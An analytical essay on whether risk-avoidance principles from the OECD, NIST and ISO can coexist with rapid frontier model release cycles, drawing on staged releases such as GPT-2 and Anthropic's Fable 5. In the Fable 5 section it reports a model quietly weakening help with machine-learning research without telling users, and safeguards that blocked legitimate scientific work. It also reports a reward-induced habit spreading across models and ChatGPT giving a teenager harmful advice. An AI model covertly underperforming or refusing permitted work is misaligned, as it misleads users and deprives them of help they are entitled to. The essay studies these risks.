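# Whether the risk-avoidance principles of responsible AI can coexist with fast, iterative AI development

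## What responsible AI principles ask for and how frontier models are made

Responsible AI is an approach to building and using artificial intelligence based on published commitments that AI should be safe, reliable, fair, accountable and subject to human control. Organisations put these commitments into practice through risk management, which means routinely identifying what could go wrong and deciding what to do about it. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, such as the latest in OpenAI's GPT series or Anthropic's Claude series. Companies make these models largely by experiment. They train a model, find out what it can do, correct it and build the next one. The time between releases has been shrinking.

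Responsible AI principles might conflict with fast, iterative development. To follow them, a company has to identify risks before they do harm and hold back when it cannot reduce them, but companies that build frontier models learn what many of the risks are by building the models.

### From principles to risk management

The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) was the first intergovernmental standard on AI. The OECD has 38 member countries, and its recommendations carry political weight but are not legally binding. This one contains five principles, covering inclusive growth and well-being, human-centred values and fairness, transparency, safety, and accountability. The safety principle bears most directly on the pace of development. Under it, AI systems should function appropriately in "normal use, foreseeable use or misuse, or other adverse conditions"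 and should not pose "unreasonable safety risk". This wording permits some risk, and it presupposes that someone can foresee how a system will be used or misused.

The OECD also expects everyone who develops or operates AI to continually apply "a systematic risk management approach to each phase of the AI system lifecycle". The OECD's 2024 revision added that people should be able to override, repair or safely retire a system that risks causing undue harm. Armed forces have written their own ethical principles, and the European Union has turned some of these duties into law.

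The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) turned principles like these into a procedure in its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2023). The framework is voluntary, applies to any sector, and is being revised. It measures risk by combining the probability of an event with the size of its consequences, so a rare catastrophe and a frequent nuisance can both rank high.

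NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) sets out the framework's four functions. Under *govern*, an organisation decides who is responsible for what and how much risk it will tolerate, and its executives take responsibility for decisions about development and deployment. Under *map*, staff record the system's purpose, its users, the limits of its knowledge and the harm it could cause. They should then know enough to make an initial "go/no-go decision" about whether to design, develop or deploy it. *Measure* covers testing, both before deployment and regularly afterwards. The framework's most demanding item falls under this function and has the organisation demonstrate that the system is safe, that the remaining risk is within its tolerance, and that the system can fail safely when used beyond the limits of its knowledge. Under *manage*, the organisation decides whether to proceed, ranks the risks, responds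 to them and keeps a means of switching the system off.

NIST lists four possible responses to a serious risk: mitigating, transferring, avoiding or accepting it. For a model that could help people break into computer networks, mitigation might mean filters that block requests for that kind of help. Transfer might mean a contract or an insurance policy that moves the cost of harm to someone else. Acceptance means releasing the model knowing that some people will misuse it. Risk avoidance means not doing the thing that creates the risk, which in this case is releasing the model or even training it.

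In *Framing Risk* (2023), the opening chapter of its framework, NIST says that where significant harm is imminent, severe harm is already occurring or catastrophic risks are present, development and deployment of an AI system "should cease in a safe manner until risks can be sufficiently managed". Because this covers development as well as deployment, a company cannot satisfy NIST simply by keeping a dangerous model in-house.

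In the same chapter, NIST prescribes no level of tolerable risk and leaves organisations to define their own where laws and sector rules do not. It also warns that trying to eliminate negative risk entirely can be counterproductive, because nobody can eliminate every failure and the attempt wastes scarce resources. Developers are therefore told to stop in some cases but given no numerical threshold for deciding whether a particular model is one of them.

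Organisations can follow these principles without getting everything right the first time. The current edition of ISO 31000, the general risk management guideline from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), states that "managing risk is iterative" and that new experience, knowledge and analysis can lead an organisation to revise its controls at every stage (ISO, 2018). ISO's newer standard for managing AI, ISO/IEC 42001, follows a Plan-Do-Check-Act loop (ISO, 2023).

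Practitioners such as Allison-Hope, Kelley and colleagues (2025) agree, arguing in *Ten Insights From Other Domains That Inform Responsible AI Frameworks* that risk assessment should be an ongoing priority rather than a one-time task. They also recommend a test from the UN's guiding principles on business and human rights, which grades a harm by how many people it affects, how grave it is and whether it can be repaired. Any method that relies on fixing mistakes afterwards depends heavily on the harm being repairable.

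Developers and risk managers both work iteratively, but they start in different places. NIST expects most organisations to set up governance first, then map what the system is for and what it might do. A frontier developer can do only part of that mapping before the model exists.

### How developers make a frontier model

Work on the model itself begins with pre-training. Engineers collect an enormous amount of text and other data, and train a neural network (a program whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers) to predict the next word. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm adjusts the numbers slightly to make the correct words more likely. The engineers save copies of the model during training, called checkpoints, so that they can test a partly trained model, compare it with an earlier version, or go back if the run goes wrong.

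The developer chooses the data, the size of the network, the amount of computing and what the network is trained to predict, but does not specify its abilities. The network develops abilities during training because they improve its predictions. For example, learning something about programming or chemistry helps it predict the next line of a program or a chemistry lecture. A trained network has no lines of code that an engineer can point to for each ability, as there are for each function in ordinary software, so the main way to learn whether it can do something is to have it try.

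Testing can show that a model has an ability, but it can't easily show that the model lacks one, because a failure may only mean that the tester asked badly. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) note in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that what a frontier system can do depends on the context, the prompt, the tools that users connect to it and the other systems around it. A developer can be fairly confident that a larger model with more training will be better overall, but predicting which abilities will appear, or when, is much harder.

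Pre-training produces a model that continues text. To turn it into an assistant, developers use fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model tries tasks and an algorithm adjusts it towards behaviour that scores well. The score may come from human raters, another model or an automatic check, such as whether code passes its tests. At this stage developers do specify beforehand how they want the model to behave. Anthropic trains Claude on a written "constitution", which grew from 2,700 words in 2023 to 23,000 in 2026.

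However, training does not always produce the behaviour a developer specifies. OpenAI's models, for example, developed a habit of mentioning goblins, gremlins and other creatures. The company traced the habit to rewards that happened to favour creature words, which it had used in training a "Nerdy" personality. Later training spread the words beyond that personality. The habit began with GPT-5.1 and became noticeable in tests of GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in April 2026. The company had released at least three other models in between. A harmful habit could spread in the same way.

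In the next stage, pre-deployment evaluation, testers examine a model's abilities and behaviour. Some tests are fixed sets of tasks with known answers. In red-teaming, people try to provoke harmful behaviour from the model. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Anthropic used both methods before it released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, and also brought in outside red-teamers.

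Many developers tie the results to capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that trigger stronger safeguards under the developer's own policy. Safeguards are measures that prevent, detect or stop harmful use or behaviour of a model. Ziosi and colleagues point out that this approach departs far from older safety practice, which limits how likely a given harm may be. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. The UK nuclear industry treats a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant-year as unacceptable and a risk below one in a million as broadly acceptable. Capability thresholds use what a model can do as a stand-in for risk, and often leave out the circumstances that determine whether an ability leads to harm, such as who is trying to attack whom.

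Company staff are often using the model by this point. This internal deployment can happen before public release or without it, and the users include the people building the model's successor. OpenAI described GPT-5.3-Codex, from February 2026, as its first model that was "instrumental in creating itself". If AI systems built more capable AI systems with less and less human input, the result would be recursive self-improvement. One proposed way to slow this is a waiting period, a fixed time that must pass before anyone may use a new model for a stated purpose.

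Developers sometimes release models in stages and use what they learn from each stage to make the next one safer, a practice they call iterative deployment. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview, a model that is good at finding security holes in software, to 11 companies and organisations, and withheld it from the public. Two weeks later Mozilla announced that it had used the model to find and patch 271 vulnerabilities in its Firefox browser. On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use. Anthropic acknowledged that, without safeguards, people could misuse the model's abilities in areas like cybersecurity to cause serious damage. As a safeguard, it routed certain requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to an older and less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8.

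Developers monitor and correct models after release, and Fable 5 needed corrections straight away. Anthropic had been "deliberately more conservative" at launch, knowing that its safeguards would catch some legitimate scientific and security work. It had also weakened the model's help with machine-learning research without telling the user. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that the policy analyst Dean W. Ball called this "shockingly hostile". Anthropic soon changed the model to refuse such requests or pass them to a weaker model, and to notify the user either way. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that the company adjusted its safety interventions again with Fable 5.1 in September. The cycle of release and correction worked well here, but the case was easy because the people affected noticed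 at once, complained in public and lost nothing that a revision could not restore.

Wide use also exposes failures that testing misses. Suppose a model misbehaves once in 100,000 requests. A test of 10,000 requests then has about a 90 per cent chance of finding nothing wrong ((1 − 1/100,000)^10,000 ≈ 0.90), while ten million requests from the public would produce about a hundred failures. The public also makes requests that no tester thought of, which is why NIST cautions that risks measured in a laboratory may differ from those that emerge in real use.

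### How short the gaps have become

A development cycle is the time from starting work on one model to starting work on the next that builds on it. Companies seldom publish those dates, so the table uses release dates as a rough substitute. It counts Anthropic's main releases, meaning those that updated the top of its model range, and lists each gap between releases under the year in which the gap ended.

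| Year | Main releases | Gaps (days) | Average gap (days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Claude (14 March), Claude 2 (11 July), Claude 2.1 (21 November) | 119, 133 | 126 |
| 2024 | Claude 3 (4 March), Claude 3.5 Sonnet (20 June), upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet (22 October) | 104, 108, 124 | 112 |
| 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet (24 February), Claude 4 (22 May), Opus 4.1 (5 August), Sonnet 4.5 (29 September), Opus 4.5 (24 November) | 125, 87, 75, 55, 56 | 80 |
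| 2026 | Opus 4.6 (5 February), Opus 4.7 (16 April), Opus 4.8 (28 May), Fable 5 (9 June), Fable 5.1 (1 September), Fable 5.2 (9 November) | 73, 70, 42, 12, 84, 69 | 58 |

The average gap fell by more than half in three years. The exact figure for 2026 depends on which models one counts. The table leaves out smaller models, the restricted Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 5, which *Claude Debuts Another Opus* describes as a cheaper alternative to Fable 5. Adding Opus 5 would lower the average to 50 days, and dropping Opus 4.8, which Fable 5 overtook within two weeks, would raise it to 70. Either way, the average is shorter than in 2025. OpenAI moved at least as fast, releasing a new model every 44 days on average from GPT-5.2 in December 2025 to GPT-5.5 in April 2026. Both companies released a model on 5 February 2026.

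Fable 5 took longer than 12 days to build. Teams work on several models at once, and some releases improve an existing model. The gaps between releases therefore overstate how quickly a company can produce a single model, but they do show how often it must make a release decision and how long each model stays current.

The full path from data to release is also short. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* page gives January 2026 as the cutoff for the model's training data, and the model went on sale about five months later. Fable 5.1 followed 84 days after that. Anthropic now lists Fable 5 as a legacy model and will not retire it before June 2027. A company that releases six leading models a year and keeps each in service for at least a year has about six to monitor at any time.

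Short gaps between releases also affect how developers judge risk. Ziosi and colleagues observe that many developers now assess marginal risk, the difference between a new model's risk and some baseline, which may be the company's own previous model. Small increases can then add up to a large one. Suppose each release adds 10 per cent to the risk of the one before, and evaluators judge 10 per cent acceptable. Two such steps raise the risk by 21 per cent. Six steps, the number Anthropic took in 2026, raise it by 77 per cent, even though evaluators would have judged each step acceptable.

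Much of what the OECD, NIST and ISO ask for suits this pace well enough. Monitoring a system in use, listening to complaints and revising safeguards are all easier when new versions come out often. Mapping a system's uses and harms before building it is harder, because it takes foresight about abilities that nobody has yet observed. Ziosi and colleagues question when a frontier developer could reasonably be confident that it knows enough to set its objectives. Demonstrating that a model is safe before deployment takes time that the schedule may not allow. Ceasing development when the risk is unacceptable takes both foresight and time, because the developer must set a limit before the model exists and then pause long enough to establish whether the model has crossed it, while competitors carry on. The question is which of the principles' demands need time or foresight that this way of making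 models does not provide.

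## Whether avoiding risk and learning from release conflict in principle

Avoiding risk conflicts with learning from release only for some kinds of harm. A developer that can spot a harm early and undo it loses little by releasing a model and then correcting it. If the harm is huge, slow to appear or permanent, the correction may come too late. People have argued about this since long before modern AI, mostly over chemicals and nuclear power, and much of their disagreement comes from having different kinds of harm in mind.

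### The precautionary principle

The precautionary principle is a rule for dealing with a threat before scientists have established how serious it is. Under a version that San Francisco wrote into law in 2003, "lack of full scientific certainty about cause and effect" does not justify postponing measures to protect against a threat of serious or irreversible damage. Aaron Wildavsky, a Berkeley political scientist, and Adam Wildavsky, a software engineer, quote this wording to attack it in an article for Econlib, an economics website.

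San Francisco's version is modest because it bans nothing and only removes one excuse for waiting. Stricter versions put the burden of proof on whoever wants to go ahead. *Averting Catastrophe* (Morone and Woodhouse, 1988) examines how US regulators handled five environmental and technological risks, and shows that they placed this burden very differently. In the mid-1970s they treated recombinant DNA research, which splices genes from one organism into another, as dangerous until scientists could show otherwise, but earlier in the century they had treated most new chemicals as safe until someone proved them harmful.

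A strict burden of proof would stop frontier development, because no developer can prove that a model has no dangerous abilities. US food law contains a rule of this kind, the Delaney Clause, which bans any food additive that causes cancer, no matter how weak the effect or how small the amount. Morone and Woodhouse report that regulators have rarely applied it. As chemists learned to measure smaller quantities, they could find traces of questionable chemicals in virtually all foods. Evaluators of AI models could end up in the same position, because the better they get at drawing out a model's abilities, the more often they will find traces of a dangerous one.

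The Wildavskys reject the modest version too. They argue that its supporters assume the alternative to a risky activity is harmless, when they should ask whether a regulation's health benefits exceed its health harms. This objection has some merit for AI. While Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public, Mozilla could use it to repair Firefox, but most software maintainers could not use it on their own code.

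However, the comparison the Wildavskys want depends on probabilities, and nobody has good estimates of these for the worst AI harms. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor point out that forecasters have no similar past events to count and no precise model to calculate from, and that their estimates often differ by orders of magnitude. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should not use such estimates to justify restrictions. For the same reason, a company that wants to release a model can't show that the expected harm is small.

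The modest version applies only to serious or irreversible damage, so it leaves a lot of room for iteration. It gives no reason to delay a model for a minor flaw, such as mentioning goblins too often, but it does give a reason to delay one that might help someone make a biological weapon, even if the evidence is incomplete.

### Who looks at the whole system

*Reconciling Agile Development With AI Safety* (Kelts and Sharma, 2023) locates the conflict in how software companies organise their work. Steven Kelts teaches public affairs at Princeton and Chinmayi Sharma teaches law at Fordham. Most technology companies use a family of methods called Agile, which replaced an older approach called Waterfall. Under Waterfall, planners drew up a detailed blueprint, and specialised teams carried it out in turn, documenting their decisions. A mistake in the blueprint might go unnoticed for months. Agile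 teams start with the simplest version a customer can try and improve it in "sprints", which often last a week. Several teams work on different features at once, and the goal changes as customers respond.

Kelts and Sharma think Agile development undermines most of the usual tools of responsible AI. Staff can't assess a product's impact properly while its intended use keeps changing. They need time to check training data before training starts, but Agile exists to remove delays. Auditors need written records, which Agile teams dislike keeping. Red-teamers may find a deep flaw, but the team applies a quick fix because it has a sprint to finish.

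Critics' most serious charge against fast, iterative development is that nobody draws up a central plan for everyone to consider. For example, one team might connect a model to a company's email, another might give it long-term memory, and a third might make it less likely to refuse questions about customer accounts. Each change might pass its own tests, but together they might let the model reveal one customer's messages to another. Each developer knows about only one piece and is paid and promoted for finishing it.

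Kelts and Sharma support this with general research on how employees overlook wrongdoing, but they present no study of an AI company. Their account also fits the software around a frontier model better than the model itself. A large training run produces one model, and deciding whether to release it is a natural occasion for someone to examine the whole. The filters, tools and instructions around the model are much closer to ordinary Agile software. Engineers can change them at any time, as Anthropic did with Fable 5's safeguards soon after launch.

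Kelts and Sharma want to keep Agile, which they credit with exposing problems earlier than Waterfall did. They would put an "ethics owner" on every team to assess the bigger picture, make companies share safety information with the government and each other, and bring back some documentation and deliberate delay. If those measures work, good management can fix the conflict. But an ethics owner on one team may miss what the other teams are doing, and Kelts and Sharma do not mention any power to stop a release. They also acknowledge the commercial pressure. Google held back its chatbot Bard for years, then released it within months of ChatGPT. A company that slows down alone may lose customers to faster competitors.

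### Finding safety by trial and error

Aaron Wildavsky made the best-known argument for compatibility in *Searching for Safety* (1988). He held that taking risks makes life safer because people discover what is safe through trial and error. He contrasted two strategies, anticipation and resilience, a distinction that a Cato Institute review called commonplace among risk managers under other names. Anticipation means predicting harm and preventing it. According to the Econlib article, this works only if people know what the harm will be, how likely it is and how to prevent it without making things worse. Resilience means learning from harm and recovering. It requires less foresight, but plenty of knowledge, wealth and organisation that people can apply to unexpected problems. Wildavsky believed that decentralised trial and error builds those resources fastest.

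A standard formula shows how many failures a clean set of tests can leave for users to find.

Suppose a company runs *n* independent tests of a model and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)^*n*. This chance falls to 5 per cent when *p* is about 3/*n*, so the company can say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below roughly 3/*n*. After 10,000 tests without a failure, the limit is 3 in 10,000. At a million uses a day, that still allows about 300 failures a day. To bring the limit down to one failure a day, the company would need three million tests without a failure.

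The true rate may be much lower, or even zero. But the formula can also understate the risk, because it assumes that the tests are independent and resemble real use. Ten thousand variations on fifty prompts are not ten thousand independent tests, and an attacker looking for a prompt that works does not choose at random. Ziosi and colleagues note that red-teamers regularly miss flaws before deployment. The public, meanwhile, would make three million requests in three days. OpenAI has used a similar argument to defend releasing its models gradually.

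Wildavsky had in mind many small, separate trials, where each failure does little harm. *When Safety Becomes Dangerous*, Reason's review of his book, says that a free society lets very large numbers of people make "small forays into the world", and that some fail and others learn from it. Users of a frontier model explore it in this way, but the developer is running one very large trial, because it gives the same model to millions of people and any flaw is in every copy. Narayanan and Kapoor mention a similar problem from the 2000s, when computer worms spread widely because so many machines ran Microsoft Windows.

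Wildavsky accepted that society should sometimes try to prevent large-scale harm, but he did not readily change his position. On 1 April 1979, four days after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, he wrote *Trial Without Error*, a letter to the editor of *American Scientist* denying that the accident refuted his view that "No Risk is the Highest Risk of All".

The accident supports him in one way. Regulators changed operator training, control panels and emergency procedures because of it, and Morone and Woodhouse report that people within fifty miles received from it, on average, less than 1 per cent of their normal yearly background radiation. But the industry could learn from the mistake because earlier precautions, backup cooling systems and a containment building, had kept it small.

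### When trial and error fails

Morone and Woodhouse identify several features of a hazard that make trial and error a poor way to control it. A trial may expose the whole world at once. The damage may be permanent or last for centuries, as when chemicals contaminate groundwater. Evidence may arrive late, and scientists needed about 25 years to build a persuasive case against the pesticide DDT. There may also be too many hazards to watch, as with the more than 60,000 chemicals in commercial use when they wrote.

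Frontier models share some of these features. A developer can offer a model worldwide on its first day. It can withdraw a model that runs on its own computers, but it can't recall one whose files it has published or a thief has copied. Feedback usually arrives much faster than it did for DDT, since annoyed users complain within hours. But Ziosi and colleagues point out that some of the worst harms develop gradually, while developers often evaluate controls on short conversations. They cite a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025 after ChatGPT had given him harmful advice in many separate chats over months.

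Developers often respond to these problems by releasing a model to a small group first. This limits harm only if the harm grows with exposure, someone notices it before the company expands access, and someone can undo it.

Illustration 2 uses invented numbers to show a staged release. A company gives a model to 1 per cent of its users for ten days, which produces 100,000 uses, and then to everyone for ten days, which produces ten million. The table compares a small flaw that costs $100 to fix each time it occurs with a catastrophe that costs $10 billion.

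| | Small, reversible harm | One catastrophic event |
|---|---|---|
| Chance per use | 3 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 million |
| First ten days, 1 per cent of users | About 30 failures, costing $3,000 | 1 per cent chance; expected loss of $100 million |
| Next ten days, all users, nothing fixed | About 3,000 failures, costing $300,000 | 63 per cent chance; expected loss of $6.3 billion |

Staging works very well for the small flaw. The company sees about 30 failures, fixes the cause and avoids most of the $300,000. For the catastrophe, the first stage passes without incident 99 times in 100, and the company learns almost nothing. From 100,000 clean uses, it can conclude only that the rate is below 3 in 100,000 (by the formula in Illustration 1), which is 300 times the true rate. The company then expands access and will probably suffer the catastrophe within ten days. If the catastrophe happens during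 the first stage, the company is warned but can't undo the damage. Staging helps even less when the harm doesn't depend on the number of users, for example when one thief copies the model.

Morone and Woodhouse recommend a different order for such hazards, with protections in place before people learn by trial and error. Regulators should first protect against the worst outcome, erring on the side of caution. They should then reduce uncertainty by testing and monitoring the results, starting with the most important risks, and tighten or loosen the precautions as they learn. Recombinant DNA research came closest to this ideal. Scientists began under strict rules, simulated worst cases in the laboratory, and gradually won looser rules as the tests and thousands of experiments turned out well.

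How well this would work for AI depends on how much a developer can find out without exposing the public. Engineers can't learn much from melting down a single reactor, because an accident could unfold in many ways and a test would show only one. AI is more like gene-splicing if the test environment contains the model, because a developer can then put copies of it through a dangerous scenario thousands of times. But the developer can't simulate everything that millions of people will do with the model. In this respect AI is closer to ozone depletion and climate change, which Morone and Woodhouse considered impossible to test realistically.

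### Changing course in time

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described a dilemma of timing in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). When a technology is new, people can change it easily but can't foresee its effects. By the time the effects are clear, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. Supporters of early release can therefore argue that nobody has the foresight precaution calls for, while supporters of precaution can argue that waiting for evidence means waiting until it is too late. Collingridge favoured choices that stay easy to correct.

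Short development cycles help with half of the dilemma, because a developer can fix a fault in the next model a few weeks later, but they don't stop people from becoming dependent on the technology. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) warn in *Load-Bearing* that AI is rapidly becoming part of the core functions of US critical infrastructure, and that adoption is outpacing the ability to guard against the risks. An electricity company that has reorganised its control room around an AI system can't remove it quickly, even if the developer has a better model ready.

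Speed can also make test results out of date.

For Illustration 3, suppose a full set of safety tests takes eight weeks and engineers save a new checkpoint every four weeks. If testers start on checkpoint 1 in week 0, they get the results in week 8, just as engineers save checkpoint 3. By then, the tested model is two checkpoints behind the latest one. In general, if tests take *T* weeks and engineers save a checkpoint every *C* weeks, the results are about *T*/*C* checkpoints behind.

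The delay does no harm if the company releases checkpoint 1, the model it tested. It matters if the company releases checkpoint 3 based on checkpoint 1's results, or if staff are already using checkpoint 3 for their own work. Ziosi and colleagues say that far less is known about how companies decide on internal deployment than about how they decide on public releases.

A company could freeze the model until the tests finish, but eight weeks of testing would take up nearly all of the 58-day average gap between Anthropic's main releases in 2026. It could use shorter tests, which may miss more. Or it could leave a safety margin by treating a model as dangerous once two more checkpoints' worth of improvement would bring it to a capability threshold. Ziosi and colleagues find that companies' thresholds often lack such margins. Setting a margin also requires predicting how much the model will improve,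 which brings back some of the need for foresight.

### Treating the conflict as a paradox

Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari (2026), in *Responsible AI*, argue that companies struggle to put principles into practice because they treat value and responsibility as a trade-off, in which more of one means less of the other, and look for the best balance. They propose treating the two as a paradox instead, meaning that they depend on each other but always conflict. Irresponsible deployment eventually destroys value through penalties, failures and a damaged reputation, while companies that are too cautious lose ground to competitors.

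One attempt to prove mathematically that avoiding risk and learning from release conflict gives each way of deploying AI a value *V* and a risk *R*. It defines a paradox as a case where one deployment can have both more value and more risk than another, value and risk influence each other, and no deployment has both the highest possible value and the lowest possible risk. An ordinary trade-off also meets this definition. For example, a driver who goes faster arrives sooner but is more likely to crash, and no speed is both the quickest and the safest. The proof therefore does not show that companies are wrong to look for a balance.

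Jafari and colleagues also claim to prove that the tension always grows when companies keep looking for the best balance. Companies respond to change with a lag, so their arrangements suit conditions that have already passed. This is a real problem, as Illustration 3 shows. But Jafari and colleagues assume that the tension never shrinks instead of proving it, because their equation for its growth multiplies absolute values by a positive term and so can never give a negative answer, whatever the company does. They describe the work as mainly conceptual, and their evidence that it is useful is four company cases and ratings from 12 experts.

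Their practical advice is easier to use. A company can accept the tension and discuss it openly, alternate its emphasis over time, apply different rules to different uses, or look for designs that improve value and safety together. Applying different rules to different uses suits frontier AI well, because the same model can write birthday poems and look for security holes. Alternating over time is a poor fit because the emphasis on governance drops to zero halfway through each cycle in Jafari and colleagues' formula, ½[1 + cos(2π*t*/τ)], where τ is the length of the cycle. A company on a yearly cycle that began in January would place no emphasis on governance in July.

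They also keep some firm limits. Their method for improving value and safety together maximizes value while keeping risk below a ceiling, and their scheme for different uses bans some outright, such as social scoring. Risk avoidance is still necessary even if the problem is called a paradox, because someone has to set the ceiling and estimate whether a new model is under it.

### Making society more resilient

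People's ability to recover from a harm depends on their defences as well as on the model. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks and argue that it must become central. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and highly capable models to remain widely available, but they also expect the pace of human and organisational change to limit how fast AI transforms society. They criticise those who rely mainly on slowing AI down or who want to protect existing institutions from any disruption, though they agree that slowing change can provide valuable time.

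In their earlier essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor use "resilience" to mean acting before harm occurs to limit the damage. Governments could set up early warning systems, require companies to report harmful incidents, protect whistleblowers and encourage defenders to use AI. They could also restrict the materials and equipment needed for biological weapons, which would hinder terrorists whether or not they used AI.

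*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) defines the goal of adaptation as reducing the expected harm from an AI ability that has spread to a given extent, whether by avoiding harmful uses, defending against them or remedying the damage. The *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025) notes that model evaluations have limited power to predict risk and proposes assessing how vulnerable and resilient a country is. For example, a model that can break into old computer systems is more dangerous to a country whose hospitals still use them.

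Better defences let people safely learn from more harms. A hospital with good backups, for example, can recover from an attack that would otherwise lead to deaths. This is a better argument for compatibility than Wildavsky's general faith in trial and error, because it explains how a society can safely run more trials.

However, many organisations need years to replace a computer system, while a new leading model arrives every couple of months. Someone may have to hold a model back while defences are built. Anthropic did this for nine weeks with Mythos Preview, so resilience in that case depended on delay.

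Narayanan and Kapoor also admit that some ways of building resilience could backfire. Making powerful AI widely available, including through models that anyone can download, helps defenders and keeps power from concentrating in a few companies. But if AI became superintelligent, the same policy could make it harder to control. They recommend going ahead cautiously and being ready to change course. This advice works only for the reversible parts of the policy, because a government can't take back models that people have already downloaded.

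When people object that clinical trials will hold back AI-designed drugs, Kapoor and colleagues ask whether researchers could make the trials faster and more efficient. AI developers could ask the same about an eight-week safety test. If they could get equally good evidence in three weeks, the results would arrive before the next checkpoint in Illustration 3, and part of the conflict would disappear.

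### Conditions for coexistence

A developer can learn from release and still practise risk avoidance if it meets five conditions:

1. Limited exposure. The first release is small enough, and the model's access to tools and data restricted enough, that people could bear the worst plausible outcome.
2. Timely feedback. Someone looks for harm and would notice it before the company expands access or builds on the model.
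3. Reversibility. The company can withdraw or repair the model, and the people it harms can recover. If they can't, protections have to come before release.
4. Current evidence. The test results describe the model that people are actually using, or the company leaves a margin for what has changed since.
5. Authority to stop. Someone can see the whole system and has the power to delay, restrict or cancel it when the evidence is bad. The same person or body can relax precautions when the evidence is good.

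Meeting one condition well does not make up for failing another. Excellent monitoring does little good if nobody can undo the harm it detects, and a safety board with full authority can still make a bad decision if it relies on reports about an outdated model.

The answer can also differ between harms from the same model. A developer may meet all five conditions for wrong answers about tax but fail the third for help with biological weapons. It can then release the model for most purposes and block the dangerous one, as Anthropic tried to do when it sent certain biology requests to an older model. But if users can get around the block and nobody could repair the harm, the developer has to withhold the model or not build it.

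## OpenAI's gradual releases, from GPT-2 to the shorter tests of 2025

In 2019 OpenAI withheld a language model because it feared people would misuse it. By 2025 the company described release as a way to make AI safer and considered its earlier restraint excessive. It released models gradually in both periods, so its record gives some idea of how much a developer learns from each step and how much it can still undo.

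### GPT-2, one size at a time

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model trained on the text of eight million web pages to predict the next word. The full version had about 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Given an opening line, it could write a page or more of coherent prose, though it sometimes repeated itself or described fires burning under water. OpenAI explained in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) that it would withhold the full model, the training data and the training code because of "concerns about malicious applications". It was worried about misleading news articles, impersonation, abusive social media posts, spam and phishing. It released a version less than a tenth of the size for researchers.

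OpenAI called this an experiment and admitted it was not sure the decision was right. It knew other groups could build their own copies, and it hoped to give researchers time to discuss what such models would mean.

OpenAI adopted "staged release" later, in May, which MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) describes as a revision of the company's original stance. OpenAI would publish larger and larger versions of GPT-2 and, as it explained in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), use the time between them to analyse risks and benefits. Meanwhile, it shared the larger versions privately with partners. Researchers at Cornell studied whether readers believed the model's text, a group at the Middlebury Institute studied how extremists might use it, and teams at the universities of Oregon and Texas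 studied its biases and how well software could detect its output.

| Release in 2019 | Parameters | What OpenAI knew by then |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | Results of its own tests |
| May | 355 million | Many others could already train a similar model |
| August | 774 million | More than five groups had replicated GPT-2, and readers found its articles nearly as credible as real ones |
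| November | 1,558 million | Readers found the full model only slightly more convincing than the August version, and OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse |

Cornell's results directly affected OpenAI's release decisions. In August OpenAI reported that 72 per cent of one group of readers had judged GPT-2's articles credible, against 83 per cent for real articles from the *New York Times*. (A person had selected some of the model's better attempts, as a propagandist would.) This result made the company more cautious. By November Cornell had rated the credibility of three sizes of the model out of 10: 6.07 for the May version, 6.72 for the August version and 6.91 for the full model. The last doubling in size had added only 0.19 points, which OpenAI said made it more inclined to publish.

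However, Cornell could score the full model only because OpenAI had shared it privately. The measurement that best supported the final release came from a controlled study that OpenAI could have commissioned without publishing anything. The public releases added several months of use, in which OpenAI saw useful products, such as code autocompletion, and no clear abuse. This evidence is weaker than it sounds because a developer can't watch what people do with a model they have downloaded. OpenAI acknowledged that it could not know of every threat.

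The partners did find that GPT-2 could be dangerous if misused. The Middlebury group trained it further on extremist material and got it to write propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism. OpenAI's best detector recognised about 95 per cent of the full model's text, which OpenAI considered too low to rely on. If 100 out of 10,000 articles come from the model, a detector that judges 95 per cent of both the fake and the genuine ones correctly will flag 95 fake articles and 495 genuine ones. About five flags in six are then wrong. In August OpenAI had estimated that a usable detector would need to be at least 99.9 per cent accurate.

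OpenAI could not recall a model once it had released it. If people had started to abuse the August version, OpenAI could still have cancelled the November release, as it had said it might. It protected the public by releasing the weakest version first. This works when danger grows steadily with model size and each step is small, as Cornell's scores suggest was the case for GPT-2.

Outside researchers disagreed about whether the staged release was worthwhile. Vanya Cohen, who had built an open copy of GPT-2, told MIT Technology Review that withholding the model slowed work on countermeasures more than it slowed imitators. Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, thought staging didn't help much because the work was too easy to replicate, but saw value in the precedent. Other developers had released larger models by November, so OpenAI's caution had delayed access to such models by nine months at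 most. OpenAI finished its schedule anyway to give the field a complete test case.

### Release as a safety method

OpenAI later stopped publishing the files of its leading models and let customers use them through an API, a connection to the company's own computers. It could then see how people used a model and cut off those who abused it. In *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022), OpenAI reported that deployment had taught it far more about safety and misuse than research alone could have, and that misuse had often taken different forms from the ones it had feared most. This is good evidence for learning from release, since experienced people failed to predict the harms of their own product.

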